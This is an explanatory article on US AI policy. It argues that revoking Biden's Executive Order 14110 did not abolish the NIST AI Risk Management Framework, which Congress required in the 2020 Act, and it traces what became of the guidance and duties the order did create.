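# Did Revoking Biden's AI Order Abolish the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

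## What was revoked, and why people think the framework went with it

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a guide to finding and reducing the harms that AI systems can cause. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023, and people sometimes assume that this also abolished the framework.

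Revoking Biden's order did not abolish the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had called for the framework in a January 2021 law, and NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order. In 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers the document for download, with a notice that the agency is revising it. The revocation in January 2025 ended a set of presidential instructions to federal agencies and the duties those instructions had placed on some AI developers.

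### What NIST is, and what the framework asks

NIST is mainly a measurement agency. It provides official time services, calibrates instruments and writes technical standards and guidance, most of which are voluntary. When NIST released the AI RMF, it described the framework as "a guidance document for voluntary use", open to any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. A company does not break federal law by ignoring it, and NIST does not inspect or certify organisations that use it.

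The document has two parts. The first discusses how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy, such as reliability, safety, security, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. The second, which NIST calls the core, sets out four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that flags possible tumours on scans. Under *govern*, the hospital decides who answers for AI tools, who may approve a purchase and who can switch a tool off, ideally before it considers any product. Under *map*, staff establish which patients the software will be used on, whether a radiologist will read every scan anyway, and what happens to someone whose tumour it misses. Under *measure*, the hospital tests the product on its own past scans, counts the missed cases and false alarms, and checks whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of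 patients. Under *manage*, it acts on the results. It might refuse the product, or accept it only as a second reader. If it installs the software, it keeps watching the error rate.

NIST explains in the framework's executive summary that the govern function applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one point in its life. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, but the hospital example covers the basics. A hospital could do everything in that example without instruction from a president.

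### Who can undo what

The belief that the framework fell with the order runs together three kinds of government text.

A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. Courts can strike it down, but only Congress can repeal it. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch, and it must rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. The next president can cancel it with a signature. Agency guidance is advice that a body such as NIST publishes under its own authority. The agency can rewrite or withdraw it, and a president can direct the agency to do so within the limits Congress has set. Guidance is therefore not especially secure, but cancelling an executive order does not by itself withdraw an agency's guidance.

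A more recent order shows that a president can change the wording of agency documents but not of a statute. On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The attorney Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the instruction covers websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents, and leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. Congress wrote that definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the same law that called for the framework. Only Congress can change it, so the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language.

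### What the revocation did in law

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (White House, 2025). AI was a small part of it. Section 2 lists more than seventy orders and memoranda, on subjects ranging from pandemic testing to offshore oil leasing in the Arctic, and the AI order is item (ggg). The entry in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal, gives only the order's number, date and title: Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Executive Order 14148 does not mention NIST or the AI RMF.

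Section 3(b) of the revoking order also tells two White House officials to review all federal actions taken "pursuant to" the listed orders, and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The revocation therefore opened a review of the documents that agencies had written on Biden's instructions, but did not automatically withdraw even those. Section 3(b) does not cover the AI RMF, because NIST released it in January 2023, before Biden signed his order that October. Section 4 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", and NIST's authority to write the framework comes from a statute.

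Three days later Trump signed a replacement AI order, Executive Order 14179, which set up a second review. As in the first review, officials were to examine only actions taken under the revoked order. The full text is on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the notes to the US Code.

The revocation immediately halted implementation of the order's safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported that Biden had required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to give the government their safety-test results before public release. These duties depended on the order, whereas the AI RMF imposed no duties that Trump could lift.

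The US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, shows the difference between Biden's order and the 2020 Act. Its editors had placed the order as a note beneath the Act's opening section. One edition of the Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* still prints the order at length. The later version that CustomsMobile copies replaces the order with a single sentence recording its revocation and keeps the chapter that Congress enacted.

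The older printing also preserves a passage in section 2(d) of the order where Biden promised to build on "the important steps that have already been taken" and named the AI Risk Management Framework as one of them. That should settle that the framework came before the order.

NIST's records also separate the framework from Biden's order. *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, a page NIST created the day after the revocation, has one list for Congress and another for presidents. The framework appears in the first, under the 2020 Act, and Biden's order appears in the second, marked "Rescinded 1/20/2025". NIST's page on the order itself, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now contains little more than a one-sentence notice that the order has been rescinded. Anyone who followed an old link there to find NIST's work on AI risk could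 easily conclude that the framework had been revoked too. Yet in May 2025, four months after the revocation, NIST (2025) issued a fact sheet that invited organisations to "Put the AI RMF into use!"

### How the belief appears in print

It is hard to find a prominent source that says outright that Trump abolished the AI RMF, but there is looser wording that could easily lead a reader to that conclusion.

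The clearest example is the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*, which said after the revocation that "there is no longer a regulatory framework for AI in place". The framework it means is Biden's order, which the article's opening says "created a regulatory framework for artificial intelligence". The article never mentions the AI RMF, but read alone, the sentence about the revocation seems to cover anything with "framework" in its name.

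Other outlets used the same vocabulary. TechRadar's *Trump revokes AI risk regulation in day one executive order* described the order's goal as a national framework for governing AI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that the order had "served as a framework" for federal agencies. Both uses are fair in the ordinary sense of the word. But "risk", "framework" and "revoked" often appeared within a few lines of one another that week, and readers may have concluded that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework had been revoked too.

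*National policy mandate shifts after EO 14110 rescission*, an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, comes closer to the mistaken claim. It says that with the revocation "the entire risk framework lost its formal anchor". If "risk framework" means the AI RMF, this is wrong, because the anchor was the 2020 Act. The phrase probably means the whole programme of work under Biden's order, which the article introduces under the heading "Framework Roots And Goals". The sentence after the quoted one says that many technical documents stayed online and kept some influence, and the article later describes compliance teams who still use NIST's framework voluntarily. The article also gets the order of events wrong, giving a NIST publication from July 2024 as an example of work that agencies did after the revocation, which came six months later.

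The Conference Board, a business research group, similarly judged that texts such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights were "likely no longer operative" once the order was revoked. The Blueprint, a White House statement of principles from October 2022, also predated the order, and Biden had named it alongside the AI RMF in section 2(d). The Conference Board's guess was reasonable for the Blueprint, because a new White House could disown an earlier one's policy paper. The same reasoning does not apply to the AI RMF, which NIST, a standing agency, wrote because Congress told it to.

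Better information was available within two days. In a section headed "Not much left to repeal?", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, who said agencies had already written the reports Biden asked for: "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Givens was talking about work the order had commissioned, and the point applies even more strongly to the NIST framework, which the order did not commission.

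### Labels and similar names

Some of the confusion predates the revocation. On 30 April 2024 The National Law Review, a legal news site, published *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024). Someone who remembered only that headline would suppose that Biden's order had produced the current framework, and would expect revoking the order to abolish it. The article describes four draft publications. One was a companion applying the framework to generative AI, which produces text and images, and the others dealt with secure software, synthetic content and international standards. None was a new edition of the AI RMF, which remained at version 1.0.

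The same article describes proposed state legislation that would give AI developers and deployers a legal defence if they had followed a recognised risk management framework. A company that dropped the AI RMF because it believed the framework was defunct might lose such a defence.

The label "Biden-era" is another source of confusion. MeriTalk applied it, accurately, to the order. The framework was also published under Biden, and its launch had the tone of his administration. His deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, welcomed the document as a way of advancing "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all". But the label is misleading about the authority behind the framework, because the 2020 Act became law nineteen days before Biden took office. NIST also records that the framework reflects the principles of an executive order issued in December 2020, during Trump's first term.

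Similar names add to the confusion. NIST has an older Risk Management Framework, a procedure federal agencies must follow to secure information systems, which specialists had long called "the RMF". NIST then announced the AI document under the headline "NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", which left "AI" out of the framework's name. The agency also publishes a Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists that framework's six functions, the first of which is govern, as it is in the AI RMF's list of four.

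The overlap in names is more confusing outside NIST, because the Trump administration did discard one Commerce Department AI "framework", the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule, issued in the last days of Biden's term, restricted exports of advanced chips. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* listed it among the rules whose fate was unclear in January 2025, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. People who remember hearing that "Commerce scrapped the Biden AI framework" may be confusing the chip rule with the AI RMF.

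Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", issued in December 2025, has a different target from NIST's document, although its title makes it sound like a successor. Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, a law firm page, summarises the order's purpose as replacing fragmented state regulation of AI with a single national framework. The order concerns a dispute over whether states or Washington should make the rules. The AI RMF is a method that an organisation can use under either set of rules.

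September 2026 brought another source of confusion. In *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, Leong (2026) reported that technology executives had joined Trump to sign a "voluntary framework for self-regulation", which a newcomer could easily mistake for the AI RMF. The renaming order also led NIST to retitle its main AI page "Super intelligence". NIST updated that page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order, and its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

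## The framework: required by Congress and published before the order

The duty to write the AI RMF comes from a few lines in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set military policy, and often includes unrelated measures. The 2021 bill ran to 4,517 pages, according to the *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and it included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress completed its override on 1 January 2021, so the bill became law without a signature from Trump or Biden.

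### What Congress required

Section 5301 of the 2020 Act added a section on AI, codified at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, to the statute that governs NIST. Under subsection (c), within two years of 1 January 2021, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The director must do this with other public and private organisations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

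Congress made developing the framework a duty by using the word "shall." For other AI work in the same section, such as research on chips or the production of clean datasets, it wrote "may" and left the choice to the director. "Work to develop" is slightly weaker than the plain "develop" that Congress used for guidance on data sharing, so a director who tried and missed the date would have had some excuse. The duty continues after the first edition because Congress also wrote "periodically update," although it set no interval.

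Subsection (c) then lists what the framework must do:

1. Provide standards, guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks.
2. Establish common definitions for the different aspects of trustworthiness.
3. Provide case studies of organisations putting the framework into practice.
4. Match international standards where that is suitable.
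5. Draw on good industry practice and on voluntary standards reached by consensus.
6. Avoid requiring anyone to use a particular technology product or service.

The second item lists the aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, bias and ethics. Congress therefore asked for the framework to cover fairness before Biden took office, though a reader might assume his administration added the subject. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out at the time, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, that NIST does not usually deal with ethics and fairness, and that its definitions could have wider effects if regulators adopted them.

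Most of the aspects that Congress named appear in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as traits of a trustworthy system. NIST combined fairness and the control of harmful bias into one trait, and added accountability and resilience. Ethics was on Congress's list, but NIST gave it no heading of its own. NIST refers readers to a separate website for examples of the framework in use.

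Congress put the framework requirement in NIST's own statute and gave it no end date. The Act also created the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a government-wide research programme that ends ten years after 1 January 2021, according to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). That end date does not apply to the framework requirement.

The NIST section also authorises money for the agency's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal year 2025, the last year covered. Such an authorisation guides later spending bills. Its expiry may make the work harder to fund, but it does not cancel the duty.

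Congress addressed the framework again while NIST was still drafting it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, best known for its semiconductor subsidies, lists "creating a framework for managing risks associated with artificial intelligence systems" among NIST's AI work, in a provision now in the U.S. Code (2022). Biden signed this law, but only Congress can repeal it because it is a statute.

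The 2022 law also amended the section on AI standards, adding a passage on testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems), but it did not change the framework requirement. Subsection (c) has the same wording in the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020) and in a copy that the Government Publishing Office certified on 18 August 2025, nearly seven months after the revocation.

### Eighteen months of drafting

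NIST began the public part of the work on 29 July 2021, almost seven months into the two years Congress had allowed, by publishing a request for information inviting views on the framework. In the announcement, NIST (2021) wrote that the framework would "answer a direction from Congress". The agency first set a deadline of 19 August for replies, then extended it to 15 September in a Federal Register notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021).

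NIST then held a workshop in October and went on to publish a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the dates of these steps, which the table lists with those of the Act and the Biden order.

| Date | Event | Days before the Biden order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The 2020 Act becomes law | 1,032 |
| 29 July 2021 | NIST publishes its request for information | 823 |
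| 13 December 2021 | NIST issues a concept paper | 686 |
| 29 March 2022 | A workshop on the first draft opens | 580 |
| 18 October 2022 | A workshop on the second draft opens | 377 |
| 1 January 2023 | Congress's two-year deadline falls | 302 |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases version 1.0 | 277 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 0 |

NIST missed the deadline by 25 days, which matters little because Congress attached no penalty to the date. Biden signed his order 277 days after the framework's release, so the order could not have produced it. By then, NIST had also finished the first complete version of the Playbook, a companion that suggests ways of using the framework.

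NIST developed the framework over about 18 months, starting with its request for information. It received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations across industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its online resource centre. The organisations that commented did not necessarily approve of the result, and the totals do not show how much the comments changed the text. Still, this history makes it hard to call the framework a White House product.

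The launch had support from both parties in Congress. NIST listed Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, among those at the event, along with an official from Biden's White House science office.

### What the documents say about its origin

NIST cites its authority in the framework's executive summary, which states the document's purpose "as directed by the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020". NIST also mentions an August 2019 federal plan for technical standards and the recommendations of an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

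Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI directed NIST to write the 2019 plan. When NIST began work on the framework in 2021, it said the project was partly a response to the same order. The framework also reflects the principles in Trump's December 2020 order on how federal agencies should use AI. So if any presidential orders helped shape the AI RMF, they were Trump's, and revoking them would not repeal the 2020 Act either.

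The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) treats the framework as finished work. Section 2(d) lists it among steps already taken, and the order mentions it five more times without ever telling NIST to write it. Section 4.1 calls for a "companion resource" for generative AI to accompany the existing framework, which it cites by document number, NIST AI 100-1.

NIST's page of mandates is consistent with all this, crediting the framework to the 2020 Act and marking the Biden order as rescinded, but it gets one date wrong. Its note on Trump's December 2020 order dates the Act to 1 January 2020. The correct date, given elsewhere on the page and in the US Code, is 1 January 2021. The mistake is easy to make because the Act has 2020 in its title. Anyone who copies the wrong date will put the deadline a year too early and conclude that NIST was more than a year late.

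### Does the legal argument hold?

NIST published the AI RMF before Biden issued his order, so revoking the order could not undo that publication. An early date is not much protection on its own, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also predated the order. But unlike the Blueprint, the AI RMF is required by a statute, which gives NIST a continuing duty to maintain a framework of this kind.

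If Congress had not passed the 2020 Act and NIST had published the framework on its own initiative, revoking Biden's order would still not have withdrawn it, but NIST could then have dropped it without neglecting any duty to Congress. If Biden had ordered the framework and Congress had also required it, the document would have been covered by the reviews Trump ordered in January 2025. Officials might have rewritten it, but Congress would still have required NIST to have a framework.

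Biden's order did give the framework extra force, which the revocation removed. Section 4.3 told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and then told officials to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. Section 10.1 called for minimum practices for federal agencies, some of which came from the framework. A company that expected the AI RMF to become compulsory through this route had good reason to reconsider when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025.

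The objection is right that the revocation ended the order's instructions about the framework, but it did not revoke the framework itself. Biden's order and the order that revoked it also had similar saving clauses. Under section 13(a) of Biden's order, nothing in it would "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law gives to an agency. NIST's authority to write the framework was therefore the same before, during and after the order's fifteen months in force.

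A president who wanted to get rid of the framework would instead have to ask Congress to repeal subsection (c) or tell NIST to withdraw version 1.0. Withdrawal would be quicker, but without a replacement it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that NIST "shall work to develop, and periodically update" the framework. It is less clear who could enforce that requirement. Congress named no penalty and set no date for a second edition, so a NIST director could probably move slowly for years before anyone could show a breach.

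### What the statute leaves open

The 2020 Act requires NIST to produce a framework, but not to keep the wording of version 1.0. NIST called the framework "a living document" and planned to number a minor revision 1.1 and to change the first digit for a major one. It also expected to hold a formal review, with outside comment, no later than 2028. A new version would satisfy the Act if it still met the six requirements.

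Those requirements govern which subjects the framework covers more than what it says about them. A revised framework with no definition of fairness or bias would not meet Congress's requirements. But Congress did not write the definitions, and NIST could replace its present ones with others that give users very different guidance. The statute gives even less protection to subjects that Congress did not list. Subsection (c) does not mention misinformation, climate change, or diversity, equity and inclusion, all of which the White House called on NIST in July 2025 to remove from the framework.

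The statute also does not require anyone outside government to use the framework. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the Act as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Congress put the word "voluntary" in the mandate, so NIST could not have used subsection (c) to make the framework compulsory.

An organisation that chooses to follow the AI RMF also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, because NIST does not prescribe a level. The hospital buying tumour-detection software would have to decide how many missed cases it could tolerate, within any other rules that apply to it. The framework would help it measure the misses and record the decision.

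Voluntary guidance can still influence what companies do. Wiley Rein's article on the 2020 Act observed that NIST's similar work on cybersecurity had proved "enormously influential" with private companies. Other bodies can also require compliance with such guidance, as Biden had planned for critical infrastructure, but they need their own legal authority to do so.

A House bill, whose text FedScoop (2026) published in May, would direct NIST to write standards that include "minimum requirements" for AI systems used by federal agencies and their contractors, with an exception for national security systems. The 2020 Act's instructions for the AI RMF do not give NIST that power.

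## The documents and duties that the order did create

Some duties under Biden's order ended on 20 January 2025, and the Trump administration replaced other policies within months, so people who believe the revocation ended NIST's AI work are partly right about the tasks that came from the order. The guidance NIST had already finished stayed in place.

### What Biden asked NIST to write

In section 4.1 of the order, Biden gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to complete most of its tasks. He asked for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF and a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide to writing secure code. He also asked for guidance on testing AI for dangerous abilities and guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

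Section 4.5 of the order also requested a report on synthetic content, meaning media that software has generated or substantially altered. Section 9 requested guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way of sharing information about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about its members. Section 11 requested a plan for promoting AI standards abroad.

| What Biden requested | Section of the order | NIST's publication | Date |
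|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 |
| Secure software practices for generative AI | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | SP 800-218A | 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines on managing powerful models | 4.1(a)(ii) | Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models | Draft, 26 July 2024 |
| Synthetic content report | 4.5(a) | AI 100-4 | 20 November 2024 |
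| Privacy guidelines | 9(b) | SP 800-226 | Draft, 11 December 2023 |
| Global standards plan | 11(b) | AI 100-5 | 26 July 2024 |

NIST released the Generative AI Profile, the software practices and the standards plan on the last day allowed. It had issued a draft of the software practices only 88 days earlier, according to NIST's document history (2024). For the testing work, NIST announced an evaluation programme, the NIST GenAI challenge, in April 2024.

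These documents are meant for different readers. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general software guide. It is for companies that build AI models, companies that build products on them, and organisations that buy those products. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) surveys technical ways of showing where digital content came from. The standards plan is mainly for government officials and the bodies that negotiate international standards.

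In January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the misuse-risk and privacy documents as drafts in its list of work under the order. The revocation mattered more for unfinished work because NIST no longer had a presidential instruction to complete it.

### The Generative AI Profile

Of the documents that the order required, the Generative AI Profile is the easiest to mistake for the framework itself. Its full title begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", and NIST says on the first page that it wrote the document "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order". A profile, in NIST's usage, applies the framework to one technology, sector or use.

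NIST begins with twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information:** easier access to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents confidently, which many people call hallucination.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm and crime.
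4. **Data privacy:** leaks of personal information, or correct guesses about it.
5. **Environmental impacts:** the energy and other resources that models consume.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too alike.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
8. **Information integrity:** cheap production of misleading content on a large scale.
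9. **Information security:** help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work or exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

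NIST then gives 212 suggested actions under the framework's four functions: 58 for govern, 39 for map, 72 for measure and 43 for manage. Each action has a code that links it to a subcategory of the AI RMF and tags that link it to particular risks. An organisation can use the tags to find actions for the risk that worries it most.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example now wants software that summarises patients' records. NIST warns that a false summary could lead a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. It explains that a language model produces text by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. The result is often accurate, but a likely sentence can be false.

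NIST attaches the confabulation tag to 18 actions. Under *govern*, it suggests setting a minimum level of performance before deciding whether to deploy the system. The hospital might reject any product that invents an allergy or a drug in more than a certain share of test summaries. Under *measure*, NIST advises against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, so a good sales demonstration would not be enough. Staff would check the sources the software cites before and after launch. Under *manage*, the hospital would monitor the software in daily use, record errors and near misses, and retrain or retire a model that fell outside its limits.

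None of the *map* actions is tagged "confabulation", though some would help with it. Under *map*, NIST suggests that organisations compare outputs with known facts and use fact-checking techniques, but it tags both actions "information integrity". A hospital that searched only for "confabulation" would miss them.

The Profile also suggests no actions for some AI RMF subcategories, because NIST drew on a public working group that concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems as well. Some of the Profile's evidence is now old. It cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, but those results come from models from 2024 or earlier and are not a sound basis for judging current ones.

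### Why finished guidance outlives the order

NIST carried out that part of Biden's order when it published a document, so the revocation could cancel only unfinished work. Withdrawing a published document required a separate decision by NIST or an official with authority over NIST.

NIST also had legal authority for this kind of work without the order. It lists support for "technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI systems" among the tasks that Congress gave it in the 2020 Act. Biden's order determined which guidelines NIST wrote first and how quickly. Under the Act, NIST could have written a guide to generative AI risks without being told to, and it can still keep one available.

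NIST was already planning for the guidelines to last. In an autumn summary, *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), it encouraged people working with AI to use the guidelines and suggest changes for possible revisions. It also wanted to bring the guidelines into international standards, which no US president can revoke.

The revocation removed some duties to keep guidance current, including Biden's instruction that the commerce secretary develop guidance on synthetic content and update it periodically. The 2020 Act requires NIST to update the AI RMF but does not mention a generative AI companion, so NIST could leave the Profile unchanged for years without clearly neglecting a duty. Because the field moves so fast, a lack of updates may damage the Profile more than the revocation did.

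### The review that Trump ordered

The finished documents still had to pass the review in Trump's replacement order, Executive Order 14179. Section 2 of that order sets a new policy of keeping and extending the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and people's well-being.

Section 5(a) (Federal Register, 2025) required the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Working with the agencies, they had to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not finish a change immediately, officials had to grant whatever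 exemptions the existing rules allowed until the change was final.

The Generative AI Profile, unlike the AI RMF, clearly fell within this review, and Trump's test was broad. An official could argue either that its 212 precautions slow American companies down or that they help those companies sell products customers trust. The wording "may be inconsistent" would have let officials act on a suspicion.

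Trump told the reviewers to start immediately but set no date for them to finish, and he did not require them to publish their findings. The best evidence of what they did to NIST's work is therefore what happened to each document:

| Document | Position after the review began |
|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | NIST still listed it in June 2026 |
| Secure software practices (SP 800-218A) | NIST still posted the page in April 2026, with its reference to the order |
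| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | NIST still had it in its catalogue in July 2026 |
| Global standards plan (AI 100-5) | NIST issued a lightly edited version in April 2025, and still posted the page for the original in May 2026 |

The standards plan is the only one of the four finished documents that NIST is known to have reissued. In the summary of the original, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues (2024) quoted Biden's order and wrote that the plan "fulfills the EO's mandate". In the summary of the reissued version, which has the same title, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) left out the order and described the changes as "minor editorial updates". The timing suggests that the edits were a response to the new administration, but Dunietz and colleagues do not attribute them to the review. NIST includes the 2025 version on its AI Resource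 Center, a website that helps organisations use the AI RMF.

NIST made a similar change to its web page for the framework. In January 2025, NIST (2025) still stated there that it had developed the Generative AI Profile "in part to fulfill" Biden's order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that explanation but still offered the Profile. It left such references elsewhere. The Profile still names Biden on its first page, and Booth and colleagues still state in their summary that they wrote their software guide to support his order.

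This uneven editing looks more like tidying than an attempt to remove the documents. The reviewers may have approved of them, decided that voluntary guidance was not worth the trouble of withdrawing, or never reached a decision. An organisation that used the Profile on 19 January 2025 could still use the same text in 2026.

Booth and colleagues wrote the AI software guide to accompany version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, and NIST has since published a draft of version 1.2. Unless NIST also revises the guide, readers may eventually have to work out how its advice applies to the new version.

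### What ended or changed

The biggest loss was the reporting duty for developers of the most powerful AI models. In section 4.2, Biden had told the commerce secretary to require reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

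Unlike the request for a Generative AI Profile, this duty required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", so it depended on a continuing instruction from the president. Trump revoked that instruction on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act remained law, and a later president could try to use it to require such reports again.

The reporting duty would also have given some of NIST's voluntary work legal force. Companies were free to ignore NIST's advice on testing, but the order would have required them to report to the federal government how their models performed in tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidance. Until NIST produced that guidance, they had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication.

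Biden's instructions to other agencies to use the AI RMF also ended. Besides the plans for critical infrastructure, he had told the State Department and the US Agency for International Development to build the framework's principles into a handbook on AI in developing countries. He had also wanted federal agencies to follow minimum practices in their own use of AI, including checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and offering human review of decisions that went against them.

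The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies use and buy technology, had turned those requests into two memoranda, M-24-10 on the use of AI and M-24-18 on its purchase. The revocation did not automatically cancel either one. In section 5(b) of the replacement order, Trump gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise them as necessary to fit his policy. OMB replaced them slightly late, in April, with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing.

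The US AI Safety Institute also survived in a changed form. NIST had created it to continue work that the order had "set in motion", and the institute's pages hosted the draft guidance on misuse risk. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone looking for the old name afterward might reasonably have concluded that Trump had closed it.

### What lawyers and industry expected

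In January 2025, the law firm Baker McKenzie and the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, expected that guidance agencies had already issued would stay in place. Winston & Strawn, another law firm, put more emphasis on the uncertainty.

Baker McKenzie and the trade group were right about NIST. All four of its finished documents remained available more than a year later, and the one that NIST reissued changed very little. Their expectation held less well for OMB's memoranda, which were also issued guidance but lasted less than three months after the revocation. Trump had named both memoranda and set a deadline for revising them, but he did not single out any NIST document. The memoranda also gave agencies instructions, so leaving them in force would have kept the government on Biden's AI policy, whereas NIST's advice could stay online without committing the new administration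 to anything.

Winston & Strawn's caution was still sensible at the time, because nobody outside the government could know which documents the reviewers would object to, and Trump's test could have covered any of them. But the uncertainty gave companies little reason to stop using the Generative AI Profile in the meantime. The Profile had been voluntary under Biden, and they could keep following it even if NIST withdrew it.

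## The 2025 call to revise the framework, and where it stands

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). This recommendation would make little sense if the framework had ended with Biden's order six months earlier. NIST has since announced that it is revising the framework, but there was no sign of a public draft by early December 2026, and version 1.0 was still the current edition.

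### A recommendation to NIST

Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, called for the Action Plan and also set up the review of actions taken under Biden's order. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held the three White House posts responsible for that review, wrote the plan. The review did not cover the AI RMF, but the plan gave them another way to ask for changes to the framework.

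America's AI Action Plan clearly treats the order and the framework as separate. Early on, it credits Trump with "rescinding Biden Executive Order 14110", and a few paragraphs later it recommends revising the framework.

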